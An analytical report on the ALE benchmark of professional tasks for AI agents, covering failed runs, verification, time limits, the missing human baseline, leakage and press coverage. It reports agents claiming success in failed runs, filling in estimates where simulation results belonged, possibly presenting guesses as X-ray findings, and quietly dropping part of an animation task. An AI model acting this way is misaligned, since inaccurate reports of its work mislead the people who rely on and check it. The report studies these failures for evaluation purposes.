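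A direct test of whether the agents failed mainly from lack of knowledge would be to give them an expert's written procedure for each failed task and run it again. If lack of knowledge is the main cause, many of the failures should become passes. If the agents still stop early or ignore instructions, the main cause is something else. Sun and colleagues report no such test.

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58 of the original tasks in Claude Code, including at least 38 that Opus 4.7 failed. Finding out which kinds of failure have become rarer would require the same analysis of Opus 5.5's runs.

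### Four failed runs

Besides the mould simulation, Sun and colleagues describe four failures of the same configuration in detail.

**Orchestral transcription (score 0).** The agent had to use the notation program Dorico to turn a recording into sheet music for 27 instruments. It had to deliver a PDF of the sheet music, a MIDI file (which stores the notes so that a computer can play them) and a screenshot of the program. The agent found a Dorico project that matched the piece and exported the MIDI file, but nothing confirms that it produced the PDF or the screenshot. The scoring program requires all three files, so it gave 0 without comparing any notes. With all three, pitch and rhythm would have counted for 30% each, dynamics for 20%, and the choice of instruments and the page layout for 10% each.

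The agent may not have transcribed anything. If the project it found already contained the notes, it could have exported them without processing the recording, and a complete set of files might still have earned a good score.

**Green-screen compositing (score 0).** The agent received a clip of a bird in front of a green screen and a still image of how the finished shot should look. It had to use the video editor DaVinci Resolve to replace the green screen with a sky and match the still. The agent used Resolve and exported a plausible video of a bird against a sky, but the shot didn't match the still.

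The scoring program has a gate that checks whether the bird is intact. It then compares outlines in sampled frames with the reference, and an AI judge confirms that the agent really edited the clip. Sun and colleagues don't say which check produced the 0, but it was most likely the gate, since comparing outlines would usually give some credit. They attribute the failure more to misreading the visual goal than to trouble with the software.

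**Character animation (score 0.43).** The agent was given a motionless 3D figure of a singer and a video of the movements to copy. In Blender, it had to build a skeleton of 19 bones with specified names, animate it, and submit the Blender file and a preview video. It delivered both files with a working animation, which was enough to pass the gates.

The agent then lost credit for the movement. The preview lasted about 4 seconds and the original about 13.6, so more than two-thirds of the performance was missing. The agent had also stopped the figure's surface from distorting by making the movements smaller, which left out part of what the task asked for.

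**Chest X-ray adjudication (score 0.33).** The agent had to inspect nine X-rays in MicroDicom, choose the better of two readers' boxes on each, and fill in three tables: the chosen boxes, a decision log, and the final impressions. It filled in all three tables for all nine cases, so it met the format requirements.

Many of the answers were wrong. A chosen box counts only if it comes from the right reader and the area it shares with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The other two tables must match the hidden answers exactly. The log of the run contains a detailed review of only a few images. For later cases, the agent relied on the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb. Guessing would pick the right reader about half the time, so partial credit on this task is weak evidence of skill at reading X-rays.

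These runs are hard to fit into the failure categories. The green-screen run could count as a wrong strategy or, because a video editor would have avoided the mistake, a gap in knowledge. No category covers misreading an image. The X-ray run could count as a wrong strategy, an unfinished job, or invention if the agent presented guesses as findings. Sun and colleagues don't say how GPT-4o labelled either run.

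### Failing to notice the failure

In three of the four runs, the agent could have spotted the problem by listing the files in the `output` folder, comparing a frame of its video with the still, or comparing the lengths of the two animations. In the X-ray run, it couldn't look up the right answers, but it could have gone back to the images it had barely examined. Similarly, in the mould run, the agent filled in estimates where it should have had simulation results.

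Studies of other benchmarks suggest that agents often fail to notice their own mistakes. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) analysed 310 runs on IT work such as diagnosing faults in computer systems. The strongest predictor of failure was incorrect verification, where an agent wrongly concludes that its work is right.

More checking doesn't necessarily help. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, Park (2026) found that agents working on difficult command-line tasks often misread the task, then design a check based on the same misreading. The check passes and the agent declares the job done. Turing, the AI data company that published Park's article, reported in a newsletter that 76.4% of successful runs and 76.8% of failed runs included a validation command. Agents claimed success slightly more often in failed runs (84.3%) than in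 successful ones (80.6%).

In the animation run, the agent could have caught the missing 10 seconds by comparing the preview's length with the original video's, but not by checking only that the preview existed and contained movement.

Stopping early and wrong output format together account for 27% of failures in the ALE study, whereas Turing found that only 1.8% of failures happened at delivery. In the rest of Turing's failures, the agent produced a usable file with the wrong content. ALE tasks often require several files with exact names and structures, which creates more ways to fail at the end. The two studies also tested different agents, so this comparison doesn't show whether delivery has improved over time.

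ALE has no failure category for poor checking, so these cases are probably spread across several categories. In the June talk, an audience member asked whether the evaluation captures how agents fail, and the answer in Snorkel AI's transcript was "Partially". Milestones can show where some runs went wrong, and the group gives AI developers full records of the runs so they can diagnose the rest.

### Why agents avoided graphical software

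Graphical software is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks (about 52). Sun and colleagues categorized each agent's tool calls and found that graphical actions were only a small share in most configurations. Agents mostly wrote scripts and typed commands instead, though the mix varied with the model and the harness.

The two shares measure different things, so there is no reason to expect 34% of tool calls to be graphical. One script can replace hundreds of clicks, and a task built around a graphical program still involves reading and moving files. But graphical work also takes many calls, because an agent may need a screenshot, a click and another screenshot to open a menu. A small share of calls therefore means agents did very little work through graphical interfaces.

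Sun and colleagues think that agents improvise scripts because they don't know the specialist software. Speed is a simpler explanation. The speaker in the June talk estimated that agents work about 50 times slower through a graphical interface than on the command line. Many of the harnesses also began as command-line tools. An agent that knows a program well could therefore still sensibly prefer a script.

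Because ALE scores only the result, avoiding the screen is a mistake only when the task depends on what the screen shows, as with the X-rays, where coordinates were a poor substitute for the images. The speaker also said that much commercial software has an incomplete command-line interface or none, so agents sometimes have to use the graphical one. He expected graphical control to become practical for many jobs if it were only five times slower.

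Trouble with the graphical interface caused only 4% of the classified failures, about five runs. This could mean that the desktop tools worked well, or that agents seldom used them. The detailed examples partly support the first explanation, since the agent set up the simulation in Moldex3D and exported a video from Resolve. Testing whether avoiding graphical software lowered the scores would require running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the desktop tools.

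### Would more time have helped?

Few agents ran out of time. Across all configurations, 3.8% of runs hit the five-hour limit, and the share was highest in the hardest tier:

| | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that hit the limit | 3.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Their mean score | 39.2 | 17.7 | 1.3 |
| Mean score of other runs | 48.6 | 25.9 | 7.0 |

Even if every run that hit the time limit had passed, the average pass rate would have risen by at most 3.8 points. The real gain would almost certainly have been much smaller. If extra time had brought these runs up to the mean score of the other runs, the overall mean score would have risen by less than 0.4 points in each tier.

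In the Last-Exam tier, letting the runs that hit the limit continue could raise the pass rate by at most 6.4 points. That would be a large gain, since Sun and colleagues report an average pass rate below 1% for the tier. But those runs had a mean score of only 1.3, so there is little sign that they were close to finishing.

Running out of time mattered more in some harnesses than in others. In Terminus, a command-line harness, runs that hit the time limit averaged 0, while its other runs averaged 35.8. In Codex, runs that hit the limit averaged 35.1 and the others averaged 36.8. Codex may have saved usable work along the way while Terminus left nothing to score, though the averages for runs that hit the limit come from a small number of runs in both harnesses. Even in Terminus, raising those runs to the average of the others would have added only about 1.6 points to the mean score.

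Opus 4.7 in Claude Code used very little of its five-hour limit. In the earlier version of the results, its runs took 51 hours in total, or about 20 minutes per task. On Last-Exam tasks, it averaged about 33 minutes and had a mean score of 2.1. Raising the limit to ten hours would have made no difference to most of these runs.

Using more of the five hours might have helped. The agent could have examined all nine X-rays, or waited for the mould simulation if there was enough time for it to finish. GPT-6.1 Terra's mean score rose by about four points between its lowest and highest effort settings, so extra work can raise scores. But an agent that has misread the task, or wrongly decided that it has finished, would also need a way to discover its mistake.

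## What do the scores show about whether agents can do these jobs?

In the June talk that Snorkel AI transcribed, the speaker said agents were "nowhere near reliable" on the professional work in ALE. Sun and colleagues write that a future agent that passes the exam would show "readiness to carry out sustained, economically valuable work in that profession".

The June scores support the claim about reliability. Nobody could have left an agent to do a task like these unsupervised and counted on a correct result. But the scores don't show how agents compare with people, because no people were tested. A high score would also be weaker evidence of readiness than Sun and colleagues suggest, because a job includes a lot of work that ALE can't score.

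### There is no human score

The group built ALE partly to check a forecast. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), Sun said the exam was meant to verify predictions that agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Snorkel AI gave the same reason in its launch post and called the results "a reality check". (Snorkel AI sells data and evaluations, so it benefits if people think agents need more of both.)

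Sun and colleagues report no human scores, so their results can't show whether agents surpass people. Their engineers did trial runs and their experts checked the reference answers, but the paper describes no test in which a second professional worked from the same instructions and was scored by the same program.

Each ALE task comes from a project that an expert finished, which shows that people can do the work. This doesn't replace a human score, because it doesn't show how often a different expert would get full credit. That rate probably varies a lot between tasks. A competent engineer who runs the mould simulation correctly should get nearly the same numbers as the reference. But the chest X-ray task exists because two readers drew different boxes on the same images, and full credit requires agreeing with the hidden answer on all nine cases, so a good radiologist could easily miss one.

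Long tasks are also hard to complete without a single error. Suppose a careful analyst extracts the staff details from 300 company reports and has a 99% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect workbook is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Unless the scoring program allows a few mistakes, this analyst would nearly always fail, though most employers would be happy with the work.

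The agents' five-hour time limit further complicates the comparison, because many experts wouldn't finish in that time. People working under the same rules might pass fewer than the 24% of tasks that the best agent passed in June, while people working at their normal pace might pass nearly all the tasks. Either pass rate could be called "human level", but ALE has no data on them.

Some benchmarks do measure people, and the results can be surprisingly low. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how often people solved each of its games. Across 12 of those games, people succeeded in 68 of 151 plays, or 45%, and in the hardest of the 12 they succeeded in only two of 12. These were puzzles rather than professional work, so we can't infer from the 45% how experts would do on ALE. But an agent that scored 40% on those games would be close to the human rate, and a reader who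 assumed that people score 100% would badly underrate it.

A human baseline for ALE would be practical. Having one professional attempt each public task, with the same five-hour limit, would take at most 760 hours. The 250 experts who contributed could do this in about three hours each, provided nobody attempted their own task. Testing a second group without the time limit would take longer, but even 20 or 30 tasks would give a rough idea of how they perform.

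### What a one-in-four success rate is worth

An employer cares less about the pass rate itself than about how much time the agent saves. Suppose an expert needs *H* hours for a job and *V* hours to check an agent's attempt at it, and the agent passes a share *p* of such jobs. If a failed attempt is worthless, the expert has to do the job again from the start. Ignoring the agent's own cost, which is usually small compared with an expert's pay, the average saving per job is:

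saving = *pH* − *V*

The agent is therefore worth trying if checking its work takes less than a share *p* of the time the job takes. For a 40-hour job and a 24% pass rate, the employer saves 5.6 hours on average if checking takes four hours, and loses 2.4 hours if it takes 12. (The job length and checking times are invented.) At the 47.5% that the leading model has reached on version 1.1, the employer would save seven hours on average even with the 12-hour check.

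If a failed attempt still saves the expert a fifth of the work, the average saving in the example rises by about six hours, enough to make the 12-hour check worthwhile at a 24% pass rate. Some failed attempts could easily save that much, such as a financial workbook with one wrong line that the expert can find quickly, but others save nothing, such as the mould run's mixture of guesses and simulation results. ALE's mean score doesn't distinguish these cases because it measures how much of the output matches the reference, not how long the output would take to fix.

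The formula also assumes that the expert catches every failure. ALE's scoring programs have a reference answer, but an employer usually doesn't, since having one would mean the work was already done. Benjamin Liu, a Stanford doctoral student who worked on the benchmark, considers this a bigger problem than the pass rate. UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026), which reposts part of a Daily Californian story, quotes him as saying that agents often give plausible but subtly wrong answers. In science, he says, "a confident wrong answer is more dangerous than no answer", because other people may build on it.

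Liu gives no figures, but the failures described earlier fit his account. The X-ray tables were complete and correctly formatted but contained many wrong answers. An agent's own report is little help either, since the agents in Turing's study usually claimed success even when they had failed. On work like this, *V* can be nearly as large as *H*, in which case even a high pass rate saves very little.

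The score also depends heavily on how good the work has to be. The same person might write a summary for a team meeting and a filing for a regulator, which have to meet different standards. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes a study that rated AI output on work tasks. As of late 2025, models reached a 7, or "minimally sufficient", on roughly 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%. ALE's pass rate counts only full credit, and how demanding that is depends on the tolerances each expert chose.

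### Tasks and jobs

An agent taking ALE can't ask the client to clarify a vague instruction or show a colleague a draft, and nobody sends its work back for correction. Some of the June failures would have been easy to fix with this kind of help. For example, someone watching the singer's animation would have noticed within seconds that most of the performance was missing.

In other respects, ALE is easier than a job. The group has already chosen the problem, collected the right files and installed the software, and its reviewers have checked that the agent has enough information to reach the answer. Professionals often spend much of a project on this preparation. It's hard to tell whether the extra help outweighs the lack of feedback, and the answer probably differs between fields.

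Sun and colleagues' descriptions of the fields show how much other work surrounds a single task. In manufacturing, process planners assign the machines, programmers generate the cutting paths, industrial engineers balance the production line, controls engineers write the safety logic, and quality engineers inspect the first parts. If a part drifts out of tolerance, the team compares the inspection record with the history of the process and may have to change the fixture, the settings or the cutting path. ALE's machining task covers one step in this work and ends with a simulated part, so an agent could pass it and still be no use when a real part comes out wrong.

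Protein design has the same problem. Designers work on a computer before they test a protein in the laboratory, and if it doesn't bind to its target, they have to work out which of their assumptions failed. A program can compare a design file with a reference, but that can't replace the laboratory test.

Few runs reached the five-hour limit, so agents rarely failed for lack of time. But ALE doesn't test whether an agent can keep a two-week project on track while the requirements change, because none of its tasks last that long. The speaker in the June talk partly accepted this. He expected future versions to include longer tasks and tasks for several agents working together, and probably to specialise by field.

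### Only work that a program can check

The screening behind ALE's list of fields kept 117 occupation codes, compared with 867 detailed occupations in the US classification. That is about 13% of occupations, which may differ from the share of workers. The screening excluded jobs such as driving, where the main work is physical. Even a perfect score on ALE would therefore reveal little about most occupations.

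Within the occupations it covers, ALE includes only work with a checkable result. In its game development tasks, agents reproduce an existing game and never design a new one. Its law tasks test whether an agent can calculate fees from a billing register, but not whether it can persuade a judge or calm a worried client. An agent could score near the maximum on the law tasks without being able to do most of what a lawyer does.

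This selection could make the scores overstate how well agents can do the whole job. When a program can score work, developers can use those scores to train models on it. Sun and colleagues argue that progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a verifiable benchmark. If they are right, agents will improve faster on the checkable part of each job than on the rest, and as ALE's scores rise, they will become a worse guide to the whole job.

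Another contributor, Zhenglu Li, attributes the low pass rates to a lack of people from different disciplines working to train AI models, according to the UCLA Faculty Association post. On this view, more training on specialist work would raise the scores. When an audience member at the June talk asked about training a model on ALE's tasks, the speaker said that people would do it. He said the most interesting research direction was whether such training carries over to real workflows. He would need to answer that question before treating a saturated benchmark as proof of readiness.

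He responded to the broader worry about gaming by saying that benchmarks should be improved rather than abandoned. He conceded that a high score doesn't always mean a model is good, but said he wouldn't mind if agents saturated a benchmark made of real workflows, since that would mean they could do the work. This is reasonable for the tasks themselves, because an agent that reliably produced collision-free cutting paths for new parts would be valuable to a factory even if it could do nothing else. But ALE doesn't collect the evidence needed to conclude that an agent that can do those tasks is ready for a profession.

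### Do the public tasks represent the full pool?

The group compared Opus 4.7's pass rates by domain on the public set and the full pool and found a correlation of 0.89. This supports the claim that domains that are hard in the public set also tend to be hard in the full pool.

The full pool had a higher overall pass rate than the public set, because the public set includes the whole Last-Exam tier. The correlation of 0.89 doesn't measure this difference, since it would be the same if the agent had passed twice as many tasks in every domain of the full pool.

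Sun and colleagues don't state the pass rate on the full pool, but a rough calculation shows how much the share of very hard tasks could affect it. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed none of the 38 Last-Exam tasks in the public set and 32% of the other 114. About 1,170 tasks in the full pool have finished quality control. If the 38 Last-Exam tasks are the only ones that hard and the agent passed 32% of the rest, its rate on the full pool would be about 31%, compared with 24% on the public set.

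The check also compares the public tasks only with the rest of ALE, not with the economy. Most of the institutions the contributors list are universities, and some tasks, such as calculating how silicon absorbs light, are research that few people do for a living. The overall pass rate counts each task once, regardless of how many people work in the occupation it comes from.

A method used by Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford could improve on this. As The Batch's *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations* describes, they matched examples from 43 agent benchmarks to the computer-based work activities in O\*NET, then added up the workers and wages in each occupation. They found that the benchmarks lean towards software development, while most people do more varied work. ALE covers many more fields than those benchmarks typically do,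 but weighting its results by employment would still make them a better guide to the labour market. The weighted score would be very uncertain, though, because ALE has only two public tasks in law and one in the social sciences.

### How well the private tasks protect against leakage

The private tasks make it harder to hide that a developer has trained a model on the public ones. If a model scored much higher on public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, that would suggest leakage. A model tuned to the current public tasks should also score lower when the group replaces them.

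This protection works only if someone runs the models on private tasks. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, the page with the version 1.1 leaderboard, says the official leaderboard uses held-out private tasks. But the published scores seem to come from the public set of 122 tasks. All 15 pass rates in the November copy correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 122, which would be very unlikely if they came from a different number of private tasks. Either the official leaderboard is a separate one, or the private tasks weren't yet in use.

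The group also shares records of agents' runs with developers. These records are useful for improving agents, but they contain detailed information about the tasks that will be used to rank the developers' next model.

Even when a task is private, its answer may be public. Sun and colleagues say that some tasks take their reference material from public papers and datasets. In one Last-Exam task, for example, the agent has to reproduce a published study of bias. The study may have been in a model's training data, and many agents can search the web during the run. Professionals normally look things up in their work, but they don't normally find the answer to the exact problem they were given.

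There is no direct evidence of leakage so far. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on version 1.1 than on the original tasks, while a model that had memorised the original answers would probably have done worse. This is only weak evidence against leakage, because some tasks appear in both versions and the newer set seems easier for strong agents.

### How other tests of paid work are graded

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also use project-sized work, but people grade the results. In GDPval, experts compare the AI's product with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index uses projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork.

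| | ALE | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,490 | About 200 | About 250 |
| Time a person needs | Hours to weeks | Hours to days | Hours to days |
| Who grades | Mostly code | Human experts | Human experts |
| Comparison with people | None | A professional's version of the same task | A human baseline |

The Remote Labor Index includes a chess-style rating based on comparisons between products, with the human baseline set at 1,000. United Nations University's *Beyond the hype AIs struggle to automate remote work* reports that every model in the early results was far below 1,000, though newer models scored higher. Those results predate the agents in ALE, so they can't show how today's agents compare with humans. Because the scale includes people, it can support a statement like "far below human level", which ALE's scale can't.

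Human graders also notice problems that a program might miss. Failures in the Remote Labor Index included files that didn't match, such as blueprints of one house and a 3D image of another, and work that met the formal requirements but looked childish. A program that checks each file separately could give full credit to both. It could also fail work over one value outside the tolerance or a misnamed file, even if a client would happily accept it.

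Human grading is slow and expensive, and two experts may disagree about the same product. ALE's code can rescore saved work the same way every time, which makes it better for tracking progress from one model to the next. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come closer to measuring whether a customer would be satisfied. An agent's percentages on these tests can't be compared directly, since a preferred product, an accepted project and a perfect score are different achievements.

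### How "below 25%" became a claim about jobs

Several news outlets covered the results in July and claimed more than the data support. The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reported in its headline that "AI models score below 25% on job tasks". The percentage is correct for the June results, but no measurement supports the comparison with humans.

Kahan's *Afraid of Losing Your Job to AI?* (2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, told readers with that fear that the study would reassure them. Its summary says that the study tested more than 1,500 tasks, no model passed even a quarter of them, and every model failed completely on the most complex ones. But the agents in the comparison attempted about 150 tasks, and four of the June configurations each passed one of the hardest.

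PYMNTS made a similar mistake about the number of tasks. After introducing the 1,490 tasks, it reported that Codex had completed 26.2% of "all the assignments", a figure from the first version of the paper, when the public set had 149 tasks. PYMNTS also described the forecast under test as one about agents replacing workers in most knowledge jobs, but Sun had talked about agents surpassing humans. Employers could keep people whom an agent surpasses at a task because they still want someone to take responsibility for the result, or replace some workers with an agent that surpasses no one but is cheap and good enough.

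The numbers were already going out of date when the three articles appeared. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, and that model has a pass rate of 30.6% on the original tasks.

In the paper's discussion of broader impact, Sun and colleagues write that agents may reshape labour markets, particularly entry-level roles held by people with university degrees. They hope ALE will give an early warning, whereas ynet found their work reassuring. An employer could hire fewer junior staff even if agents passed only 24% of tasks, as long as the work is quick to check. At a 90% pass rate, it might still keep its staff if the remaining errors were costly and hard to find.
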